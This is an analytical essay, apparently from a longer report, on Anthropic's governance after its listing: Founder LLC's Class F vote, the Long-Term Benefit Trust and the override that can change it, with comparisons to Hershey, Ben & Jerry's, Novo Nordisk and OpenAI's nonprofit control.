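### Founder LLC and the Class F vote

The seven co-founders set up Founder LLC to hold the Class F share. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann is not a member, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and people often call him a co-founder.

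Each member who is still a continuing founder has one vote, however many shares they own. A majority decides how to cast the Class F vote, so while there are seven members, any four can control it.

The Class F share's votes adjust so that they always make up 50.1% of the total. If Class A has A votes, Class F has A × 50.1 / 49.9. With 7.4 billion Class A shares, that is about 7.43 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 8.43 billion votes.

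If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six divide three against three over a merger. If 60% of Class A votes favour the merger, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and it passes. A deal lawyer writing in The Legal 500 was surprised that public shareholders got the tie-breaker, though the founders also have a say in it because they hold about 23% of Class A.

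Outside investors also lost control of a board seat in the listing. loops reports that holders of preferred shares, the kind venture investors usually buy, previously elected one of the seven directors. The founders' votes now decide all three seats that the Trust does not fill. The Straits Times reported before the listing that two of these seats would go to the Amodeis and that Anthropic had not yet named the third director.

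### The gap between votes and money

After each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, the seven together held 1.67 billion shares, counting some options and stock awards, or about 13% of the shares outstanding. Their own Class A shares carry about 11% of the general votes, in addition to the 50.1%. If all seven agree, they cast about 61% of the votes.

This gap would widen if the founders sold shares or gave them away. Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. At many other companies, founders hold shares with extra votes, commonly ten each, and lose those votes as they sell or give away the shares. The table compares the two methods and assumes that every other share has one vote under the extra-vote method.

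| Founders' shares | Part of the company they own | Their votes at Anthropic | Their votes with ten per founder share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As after the listing | 12.7% | 61% | 59% |
| After giving away 80% | 2.5% | 52% | 21% |
| After giving away 98% | 0.25% | 50% | 2.5% |

The founders have pledged 80%, so with ordinary supervoting shares they would have had to choose between keeping that pledge and keeping control. With Class F shares they can do both, and seven people could control general stockholder votes with 0.25% of the company.

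Donors may keep the votes on some shares they give away. According to Financial Express, Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies over 4.6 million shares owned by donor-advised funds (accounts for charitable giving), so he can still vote those shares.

These percentages do not apply to the election of the Class T directors. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) warns against adding the Trust's power to the founders' 50.1%, because the Trust elects directors in a separate vote.

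### How founder control ends

A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by dying, leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed by the others for "cause". The rule about leaving is a sensible way to keep control with people who know the company, but it discourages founders from resigning in protest. A founder who resigned because the others had refused a safety delay would probably lose the vote that could have helped to secure a later delay.

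Founder control has no fixed end date, but it begins to wind down when fewer than three founders remain. Accounts of the timing differ. Lichtenberg writes that the founders' share ends once the number has been below three for 90 days, The Straits Times describes a transition period, and the Los Angeles Times says the arrangement lasts about three more years. These accounts are consistent if the transition begins after the 90 days and takes roughly three years. According to The Straits Times, founders' successors also count towards the minimum of three, which could prolong the arrangement.

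Founder control would therefore continue, possibly for decades, even if four of the seven founders left and were not replaced. Mowshowitz expects Class F to last until well after Anthropic expects the singularity, the point at which AI improves too fast for people to keep up.

When Class F ends, Class A holders will decide general votes and elect the directors the Trust does not choose. KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms and one group up for election each year. Staggered boards like this were once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually.

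With seven directors, the groups would have two, two and three members. If each group contained one seat for ordinary stockholders, a bidder who bought most of the Class A shares would need three annual meetings to win all three. The bidder would still lack a board majority, because the Trust's share doesn't expire. Once the founders left, the Trust would have the most power on the board, and Mowshowitz concludes that it would run Anthropic.

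### A controlled company, with warnings

KSL reports that Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust can elect most of the board. The Legal 500 instead links the status to the founders' share (Class F), which Anthropic issued just before the offering. If KSL is right, Anthropic could remain a controlled company after Class F ends.

Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from having a majority of independent directors and fully independent compensation and nominations committees. Financial Express reports that Anthropic expects to use only the nominations exemption. Most of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees. The exemption matters because it lets Daniela Amodei sit on the committee that may be able to block the Trust's choice for the seventh seat.

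Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect a stockholder vote or an election of directors, "regardless of how they vote". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* also lists warnings that the structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger, a tender offer (a bid made directly to stockholders) or the removal of directors, and that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders. NDTV Profit adds that Anthropic may delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its public benefit.

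Someone who bought at $83 could have read these warnings, so they cannot easily complain now. The Legal 500 advises founders to settle control in the charter before selling the first public share. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to add founder control seven years after their listing, which led to litigation in Delaware's Court of Chancery.

### Seven founders compared with one

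Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, according to Weinberg and Pau. Anthropic's founders as a group have about the same advantage in votes relative to their shares. But Zuckerberg can use his votes alone, whereas Dario Amodei needs at least three other founders to agree. Zuckerberg's votes are also enough to elect Meta's whole board, while the Class F share directly determines only three of Anthropic's seven seats.

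Anthropic's PBC charter does little to stop founders who want a fast release. Voting the Class F share does not by itself subject them to the balancing duty, and the directors they elect may lawfully decide for or against a fast release. The charter mainly protects founders and directors who want to go slower.

Meta's experience also weakens the idea that protecting founders from stockholders protects the public, because outside investors there were asking for more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Activist stockholders had raised the issue at annual meetings for years, and Meta had resisted them, according to The Straits Times.

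Founder control is now common among new technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years of trading, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

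This doesn't show that founder control caused the better returns. Investors most readily accept weak voting rights in companies they badly want to own, so the founders who can demand control may be the ones with the most promising companies. Three years is also too short to test the main objection to permanent control, which is that a founder who understood the business at its listing may understand it much less well 20 years later, and nobody can vote the founder out. Ritter's figures support giving founders control for a few years, but Anthropic has given it to them with no time limit.

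### Protection from the market, or seven fortunes

Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together and have stayed united through five years of enormous growth. On this view, the Class F share keeps important votes away from funds with no interest in safety and lets the founders accept a lower share price without fear of an activist investor.

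The founders have more money in the stock than almost anyone, which could bias their decisions. Each held about 239 million shares after the listing, worth about $30 billion on 4 December, so a 10% fall would cost each of them about $3 billion. Even after giving away 80%, each would have about $6 billion in Anthropic shares. By comparison, Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, held 9,410 shares worth about $1.2 million, though a charitable fund he established considered buying up to $300 million more. Requiring four founders to agree protects the company from one founder's bad judgement, but not from a bias that all seven share.

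Whether the founders' share helps safety depends on who would otherwise have those votes. In the six-month example, suppose the Trust's three directors want to wait and need one more vote. Directors chosen by ordinary investors would probably prefer to release the model, because waiting costs those investors $10 billion, while directors chosen by the founders might agree to wait. On this vote, the founders are likely to be at least as good for safety as ordinary investors.

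The founders would also be much more capable opponents of the trustees than ordinary stockholders would. Thousands of scattered stockholders would take months to organise against the Trust, and most would never try. The seven founders run the company together, can agree on a position in an afternoon, and know more about its models than the trustees do. The Los Angeles Times finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and tried to act. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the company to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

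## Who can override or change the trust

The trustees can elect directors only as long as nobody changes the Trust. Anthropic's lawyers deliberately gave other people the power to change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers call this override a "failsafe", while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch".

### Why the designers included an override

In 2023 Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees and the stockholders could agree to make important changes to the Trust. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make such changes without the trustees' agreement.

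The lawyers present this last power as protection for stockholders against the trustees. Trustees choose their own successors, so a bad group could otherwise stay in place indefinitely. Suppose the trustees gave board seats to their friends, or wanted Anthropic to stop selling Claude in a country whose politics they disliked. A court could help only if they had broken the trust agreement, but stockholders could use the override whenever they thought the trustees were doing harm.

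Morley and his co-authors explain that the required supermajority was to rise over time because people would gain experience with the Trust and a firm commitment would matter more as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. They call the Trust "a kind of modest experiment". It makes sense to keep an experiment easy to correct at first, but Anthropic also wanted trustees independent enough to weigh the public's interests against the stockholders'. Trustees would not be very independent if stockholders could easily remove them.

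### Two routes in the old charter

The lawyers did not say how large the supermajority was, but AI Lab Watch published the figures in 2024 after Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the charter. Changing the Trust's rights in the charter required enough votes for one of two routes. Both routes became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust became entitled to a majority of the board.

| Stock whose holders had to agree | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
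|---|---|---|
| First route: founders' voting common stock | More than half | 75% |
| First route: Series A preferred stock | More than half | Half |
| First route: other voting preferred stock | More than half | 75% |
| Second route: all voting stock except Class T | 75% | 85% |

The first route required all three groups to agree. Until November 2025, a simple majority of each group was enough, although Anthropic had publicly said that changes needed "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders. Stein-Perlman called that description odd and misleading if it referred to these rules.

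From November 2025, any two founders could probably block the first route. The seven founders each held between 241 million and 245 million shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express. Any five of them held less than 72% of the founders' stock, so at least six had to agree. This assumes that the charter counted the same seven people as founders, which depended on a private voting agreement.

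The earliest investors could also have blocked the first route. Their Series A shares were worth about 3% of Anthropic at the May 2026 share price, and a veto required slightly more than half of those shares, or about 1.5% of the company.

### Could investors outvote the founders?

The second route did not require the founders' consent, but anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block it. Fried and Reiter estimate that each of the seven founders owned slightly less than 2% of Anthropic early in 2026, or about 13% together. That seems too little to block the second route, but some of the other shares carried no vote, so the founders may have held more than 13% of the votes.

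If a fifth of the equity was non-voting, the founders' 13% of the equity gave them 13 of every 80 votes, or 16.25%, which was above the 15% they needed. In general, holders of a fraction f of the equity have f / (1 − n) of the votes if a fraction n of the equity is non-voting. With f at 13%, their share of the votes exceeds 15% whenever n is greater than about 13.3%.

The non-voting fraction was probably higher than that. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and would not count towards a supermajority to change the Trust. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts their stakes just after the listing at 14.6% and 13.4%, or 28% together. Part of Amazon's stake was in notes that became shares only at the listing, but notes carry no vote either. If 28% of the equity had no vote, the founders had about 18% of the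 votes.

The seven founders had little room for disagreement, though. At a combined 16.25%, each had about 2.3% of the votes. If one had sided with the investors, the other six would have had 13.9% and would have needed employees or other stockholders to vote with them. Some of the founders' holdings are also options, which carry no vote until the owner turns them into shares. Before November 2025, the threshold was 75%, so the founders would have needed more than 25% of the votes to block the second route.

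### The board's vote and the trust agreement

Stockholders could change the Trust's section of the charter only if at least 75% of the directors agreed. On a seven-member board that meant six directors, so any two of the four directors the Trust could elect were enough to block a change.

The trustees weakened this protection by being slow to fill the board seats they could fill. From May 2024 to May 2025 the board had four members, and Jay Kreps was the only one the Trust had appointed. If the rule counted only directors in office, the other three made up exactly 75%, so investors and founders could have changed the charter over Kreps's objection. The stockholder thresholds were also at their lowest then.

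Fried and Reiter also found that Anthropic could not change the number of directors without the Trust's consent, unless it added seats and the Trust elected at least half of the new ones. When the board grew from five to seven, the Trust got one of the two new seats. Under this rule, adding seats could reduce the Trust's majority to a single seat but could not remove it.

Stockholders might have been able to use the trust agreement, a separate document, to get around the charter. For example, they could have amended it so that they chose the trustees. The new trustees would have held the Class T shares and could have replaced the Trust's directors without any change to the charter.

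Morley and his co-authors say that the trust agreement and the charter used a single set of amendment procedures, which suggests that the same stockholder thresholds applied to both. But this doesn't establish that changes to the trust agreement also needed the approval of 75% of the board. Stein-Perlman warned in 2024 that the board's vote might protect the Trust only against changes to the charter. If he was right, the directors the Trust had elected could not have blocked changes to the trust agreement.

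Investors probably could not have used the override alone after November 2025. If the founders acted together, they could block the first route and probably the second, but they couldn't use the first route without the support of most preferred stockholders. The founders and outside investors therefore shared the override. Fried and Reiter describe it mainly as a power of investors, though they concede in a footnote that the founders might make it difficult or impossible to use. They expected the founders to lose some of their blocking power as Anthropic sold more shares.

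### The override since the listing

Anthropic gave the founders more power when it went public. The old thresholds had to change because they depended on votes by preferred stockholders, and the new structure has five classes of common stock. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

The founders' 50.1% of the general vote does not seem to be enough to override or change the Trust. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment and that some decisions within Founder LLC need more than a simple majority of the founders. It gives no figures for either rule. If changing the Trust is one of those decisions, a simple majority of four founders could not begin an override.

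Employees vote through their Class E shares, which Popular AI describes as carrying votes on "specified protections". These votes depend almost entirely on how much stock an employee has pledged to charity, so staff who have pledged nothing would have little say. An early employee who pledges $25 million of stock would have about 50 times as many votes as a new safety researcher who pledges $500,000, even if the researcher has pledged all of their stock and the early employee only a tenth.

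Without the thresholds for Class E, it is unclear whether a few early employees could approve a change or whether most of the participating staff would have to agree. If Class A stockholders must also consent, investors still have a veto over changes to the Trust. Otherwise, a company worth more than $1 trillion could change its system of control without the consent of anyone who bought its shares on the market.

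The Trust's directors may still be able to protect it, because under Delaware law stockholders can vote on a charter amendment only after the board approves it. The trustees' three secure directors would need only the seventh director's support to stop a proposal. As before the listing, this would not help if the founders and employees could change the trust agreement without the board.

Zinner also reports a new approval requirement for one of the trustees' four board seats. The trustees probably agreed to it, since a change with their consent required fewer stockholder votes than an override. If so, they gave up some control without being forced to. Founders who can persuade the trustees to accept smaller powers may never need to override them.

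### What happens if Class T or Class F ends

Under the earlier charter, as Stein-Perlman understood it, only the Trust could convert its Class T shares into another kind. He also found a clause that seemed to forbid Anthropic from taking away the Trust's powers while those shares existed. That clause was hard to reconcile with the override, and he suspected he had misunderstood it.

Anthropic's 2026 prospectus allows for the Class T share to end or pass to someone else, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to The Standard. If the general stockholder vote took over the Trust's seats, control of the board would work like this:

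| | Class F still exists | Class F has ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Class T still exists** | The Trust elects most directors, subject to approval for one seat, and the founders can elect the other three | The Trust elects most directors and Class A stockholders elect the rest |
| **Class T has ended** | The founders can elect the whole board | Class A stockholders elect the whole board |

The founders would therefore gain the most from ending the Trust while they still held the Class F share, because they could then replace every director who opposed them. Ordinary stockholders would gain much less, since the founders would outvote them in every board election.

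If Class F ends first, the employees' Class E shares end too. Libnanews reports that Anthropic buys back the founders' share for nothing after a 450-day transition, but the Los Angeles Times reported three years.

Neither group Mowshowitz names would then have its special votes. If Class A stockholders inherited the power to change the Trust, investors could again threaten trustees who cost them money. If nobody inherited it, the trustees would become almost impossible to remove just as they gained the most power over the company.

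### Is a trust powerless if others can override it?

Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that stockholders might control the trustees without voting to remove them. Trustees who expected to lose their powers would avoid any decision that stockholders strongly opposed. The power to override them would therefore weaken the Trust in the cases Anthropic created it for, when safety costs stockholders money. Stein-Perlman was still concerned after reading the charter, though somewhat reassured to find no major new problems.

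How much the threat matters depends on how much a safety decision costs investors. In the six-month example, their average net loss of $9 billion was less than 1% of Anthropic's value in May 2026. An investor with 1% of the company would have lost about $90 million on a stake worth more than $9 billion. To avoid such losses, at least six founders and most of the preferred stockholders would have had to join in publicly removing the people responsible for safety. The trustees could reasonably have assumed this would not happen.

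If a two-year halt let competitors take most of Anthropic's customers and the company lost half its value, investors would lose more than $480 billion. The founders would each lose billions and might also think the halt had handed AI development to less careful companies. The old override probably left the trustees free to require modest sacrifices but not to endanger the whole business.

Fried and Reiter think some such limit is necessary because trustees who answer to nobody may harm both investors and the mission. They believe this happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. An override should discourage trustees from taking extreme steps, and investors can more easily put money into a company if they know they can remove trustees who behave unreasonably. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Fried expects trustees to "back off" if investors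 really dislike their plans.

Fried and Reiter concede that the same threat makes trustees more likely to do too little for safety. But they do not expect investors to use the override when humanity is really in danger. They argue that most investors would not want to and the rest would fear public criticism or government intervention. Investors would be most likely to use it when the trustees seemed unreasonable and few outsiders would object to removing them.

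This is convincing when the danger is obvious, especially if it threatens the investors' own lives. But an ordinary board would probably stop such a release too. The Trust matters more when people disagree about whether there is any danger. In the six-month example, releasing the model immediately has a 97% chance of causing no disaster. Trustees who insisted on waiting would probably look overcautious afterwards, even if they had made the right choice. Investors could sincerely call them unreasonable, and much of the public might agree.

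The listing also casts some doubt on whether investors need their own override. If Mowshowitz is right, public investors paid $81.3 billion for shares that don't let them remove the trustees. Perhaps they wanted Anthropic's shares enough to ignore the risk. They may also have trusted the founders, who each held about $20 billion of stock at the offer price, to stop the trustees from destroying the company's value.

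No conflict has yet tested the override. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years. But a decade without conflict would be hard to interpret, since the threat of an override could have either kept the trustees reasonable or deterred them from acting at all.

### When the override belongs to founders and staff

Investors would probably use an override mainly to protect their money. The founders may be less likely to remove trustees over an expensive delay, because they have said they will accept lower profits for the sake of the mission. Founders who had seen the test results might also consider a delay sensible, even if an outside fund would see it as a pure loss.

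The founders have a stronger reason than investors to use the override in a dispute about the founders' conduct. Suppose the trustees decide that Dario Amodei has become careless and start choosing directors who will dismiss him. Under the old rules, the founders would have needed outside investors to help them change the Trust. If Mowshowitz reads the new rules correctly, the founders may need only their own employees' support to take away the powers of the Trust that is supposed to hold them to account.

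The employees' part in the override could prevent this. Many of them understand the models better than any investor does, and some joined Anthropic because of its safety mission. If the founders wanted to abolish the Trust to speed up releases, employees could withhold their votes. The trustees would need to persuade people who work on the models, which is probably a fairer test of a safety decision than whether investors approve of it.

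But employees depend on the founders for their jobs and promotions, and usually own shares. The employees with the most votes have pledged the most stock, so a delay that lowered the share price would also leave less money for causes they care about. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees did when its board dismissed Sam Altman. Class E also gives them a formal vote.

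A waiting period would make the override less useful in a dispute over a single model. If a change to the Trust took effect six months after the vote, founders and employees could still remove trustees who were damaging the company, but they could not use the vote to rush out a model that the board had delayed for testing. The trustees would also have time to explain their decision in public. But reckless trustees could do six more months of damage, so the rule might need an exception that lets a court suspend them sooner.

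## What happened at other companies with a mission-based controller

Nobody has yet tried to override Anthropic's Trust, so evidence about such conflicts has to come from other companies. Several have given a trust, a foundation or a self-appointed board the power to protect a mission. They differ in whether outsiders have invested for profit, and in whether the mission is likely to cost those investors money. Fried and Reiter sort the main cases roughly as follows:

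| Company | Mission controller | Outside investors | Conflict between mission and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patagonia | Purpose trust | None | No investor can lose by it |
| Bosch | Industrial trust | None | No investor can lose by it |
| Hershey | Charitable trust for a school | Yes | Small, because the school needs the profits |
| Novo Nordisk | Foundation that funds medical research | Yes | Small, because the grants come from the profits |
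| Ben & Jerry's | Self-appointed directors | Yes, through Unilever | Large |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | Yes | Large |
| Anthropic | Purpose trust | Yes | Large |

### Companies without outside investors

In 2022 the Chouinard family, which owned all of Patagonia, gave the voting shares to a purpose trust and the other shares to a nonprofit called the Holdfast Collective. The family still guides both. The German engineering group Bosch also separates voting control from most of the ownership. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but doesn't control the company. An industrial trust holds 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants hold the other 7%.

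Both companies show that a business can operate when one party holds the votes and another receives the profits. But if Patagonia's trustees spend $10 million on cleaner cotton, the only party that loses money is a nonprofit with similar aims. Patagonia has no investors seeking a return who could sue, sell shares in protest or refuse to buy more. Anthropic depended on people who invested for a profit, so it could hardly have copied this arrangement.

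### Hershey's abandoned sale

The chocolate maker Hershey is publicly traded, but a charitable trust holds roughly 80% of the votes and uses its income from the company to support a school for needy children. The trustees would breach their duty if they chose directors who put other aims ahead of profit, so the trustees and outside investors mostly want the same thing.

Even so, control by the trust seems to have lowered the share price. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they planned to sell their controlling stake so that the school would depend less on a single company, and Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, objected that a sale would hurt the local community and persuaded a court to halt it. The trustees gave up, and the price fell to $65.

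Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) measured the effect in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*. They used an event study, which estimates how much a share's price would have moved with the rest of the market and attributes the rest of the movement to the news. By this measure, the announcement raised Hershey's value by more than 25%, and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They concluded that blocking the sale cost stockholders about $2.7 billion and the trust itself roughly $850 million.

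Hershey's prospective controller changed within weeks while its factories and brands stayed the same, which is close to the test that nobody has been able to run on Anthropic. But buyers often pay extra for a company they can combine with their own, whoever controlled it before, so the 25% is not a clean measure of a governance discount.

The figure is also a poor guide to Anthropic, for two opposing reasons. Hershey's trustees had no mission that required them to give up profit, so the discount probably came from lax supervision or loyalty to the town. Anthropic's trustees could add deliberate sacrifices of profit to those costs. On the other hand, a takeover of Hershey was realistic in 2002, whereas few investors can have bought Anthropic at $83 a share hoping that somebody would buy the whole company.

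### Novo Nordisk and the Danish foundations

The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. One of the Foundation's four objectives is to give the company a stable basis for its business and research. The other three concern medical research, diabetes hospitals in Denmark, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, all of which cost money. Fried and Reiter conclude that the Foundation's mission depends on the company's commercial success and rarely conflicts with it.

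Denmark has enough companies of this kind for researchers to compare them. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen note that earlier studies had found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as conventional ones on average. This is surprising because a foundation's board members don't get rich if the company does well. To find out why, Hansmann and Thomsen compared 113 Danish foundation-owned companies with one another, using data from 2003 to 2008. Companies performed better where the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers.

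This finding somewhat supports Anthropic's choice to keep trustees off its board and counts somewhat against OpenAI's overlapping boards. But Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial performance. A foundation that judges managers objectively by their profits might not be as good at judging whether they are careful enough with a dangerous product, because the accounts show profits every year but not narrowly avoided disasters. The study also shows only a correlation, which could arise because successful companies grow large enough to need two separate boards.

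The Danish record shows that people without a financial stake can supervise a big company competently for a long time. But their mission hardly ever requires them to give up a large part of the profits, so the record can't show what they would do if it did.

### Ben & Jerry's and the board that Unilever could not remove

In 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for its progressive politics. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to leave the company's social mission to an 11-seat board. Nine directors chose one another and their successors. Unilever appointed the other two, along with the chief executive, and controlled finances and operations. The board could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity.

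For about two decades Unilever and the board kept their quarrels private, and the board sometimes won. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and by the board's account Unilever kept it open because the board objected.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. The board had wanted this for some time, but Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so the Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, could not just exclude the territories. The company told him it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement".

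At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger sued, and so did some of Unilever's investors. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion within a very short period, and Gioino puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion, both far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

The boycott can't have caused all of it, though. Unilever published disappointing results around the same time and warned that rising commodity prices would squeeze its margins. Within the next six months it made an unpopular and unsuccessful bid for a business owned by the drug company GSK. The states' sales came to almost $1 billion by Gioino's account, or less than 1% of a company worth about $150 billion. Nobody has separated the boycott's effect from the effects of these other events, as Klick and Sitkoff tried to do for Hershey.

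In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Zinger had been a licensee, and the board's attempt to end these sales led to him owning the rights.

The board did win some concessions. Zinger did not get the English trademarks. The board sued Unilever, and in the settlement Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups and agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective. A later amendment committed Unilever to $2 million a year for the almond farmers for at least ten years. The two sides then disputed these promises too, and the board sued again in 2024.

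Unilever moved its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a separate company, Magnum, at the end of 2025. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In August, a federal judge threw out major parts of Ben & Jerry's 2024 suit against Unilever, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Days later the company named three new independent directors. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), co-founder Ben Cohen says the company added them improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement.

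Cohen and his co-founder, Jerry Greenfield, now hope to separate the brand from Magnum and give its employees shares. According to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand*, Magnum has replied that the company is not for sale.

### Why OpenAI's board lost in five days

OpenAI's nonprofit board had much more power than the Ben & Jerry's board, because it controlled the whole business. OpenAI warned every investor in the for-profit arm that the mission took precedence over profit and that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

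On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. Press reports suggest they also thought he was releasing products too quickly and telling them too little about it, though personal tensions may have played a part.

Investors had no vote on the decision, but they and the staff could still put pressure on the board. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit arm, offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to their colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The employees risked little by making this threat, since Microsoft had the money and computers to let them continue the same work. If they had left, the board would have kept legal control of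 OpenAI but lost nearly all its staff.

The directors had also prepared badly. They told Microsoft only minutes in advance, and their public statement gave no examples of what Altman had done wrong. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, changed sides and signed the employees' letter. So did Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. When an executive protested that the directors could not let the company collapse, one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This reply may have been legally correct, but it was unlikely to win over the staff.

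On 22 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* treats the episode as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. Murati and Sutskever later left OpenAI to start competing companies. Gioino notes that neither gave their new company a mission controller of this kind.

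### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's supervision of its business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it instead kept the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new PBC. The Foundation got 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* reports that the Foundation will receive more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

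The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them "at any time", according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Holders of two-thirds of the shares not owned by the Foundation can together remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements. It can also veto certain major transactions and any change to the company's public benefit.

The company's charter lets directors consider only the mission on safety and security matters, so in the six-month example they would have to ignore the $10 billion that stockholders lose by waiting. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so directors could still release the model at once if they thought that would be better for people. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that the real reason was money.

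The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release directly, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the attorney general's terms quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The committee could therefore order the six-month delay in a single meeting, whereas Anthropic's trustees might first have to replace directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, still calls the restructuring a major loss for the public but accepts that the nonprofit kept this critical responsibility.

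The two attorneys general supervise the arrangement. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that members of the Foundation's board must meet with the attorneys general's offices twice a year, and senior people from the company must do so every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it accepts any limit on its own powers, and the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions. Hershey's history is a reason for some caution about this protection, because Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was supposed to protect a school, blocked a sale that would have made it richer.

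The main weakness is that the Foundation's board supervises a company board made up of nearly the same people. In October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and Transformer writes that they largely defer to Altman. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try to in 2023, but the result does little to weaken his point.

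The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The OpenAI Foundation has announced the appointment of another, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's Trust. Christiano joins the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can question its directors without having to defend their decisions as his own.

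Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that OpenAI's safeguards create real friction but respond to the wrong events. According to the abstract on LexBlog, Delaware designed the PBC for businesses adding a public purpose, so its rules protect directors who move away from profit. OpenAI started with a mission and added profit, so Goldblatt thinks the same rules protect directors who move away from the mission. The rules also shield directors from damages for some of the decisions that most need policing in a mission-controlled company.

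This criticism is weaker for decisions that OpenAI recognises as safety matters, because the charter excludes profit as a consideration in those decisions. Goldblatt's point about timing is harder to answer. A committee can stop a release because somebody has to decide on it. But if a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to safety research by one percentage point each quarter, that share falls by 12 points in three years without anyone having to ask the committee for approval. Goldblatt also doubts that any such structure can resist a government's demands or an executive who bypasses it.

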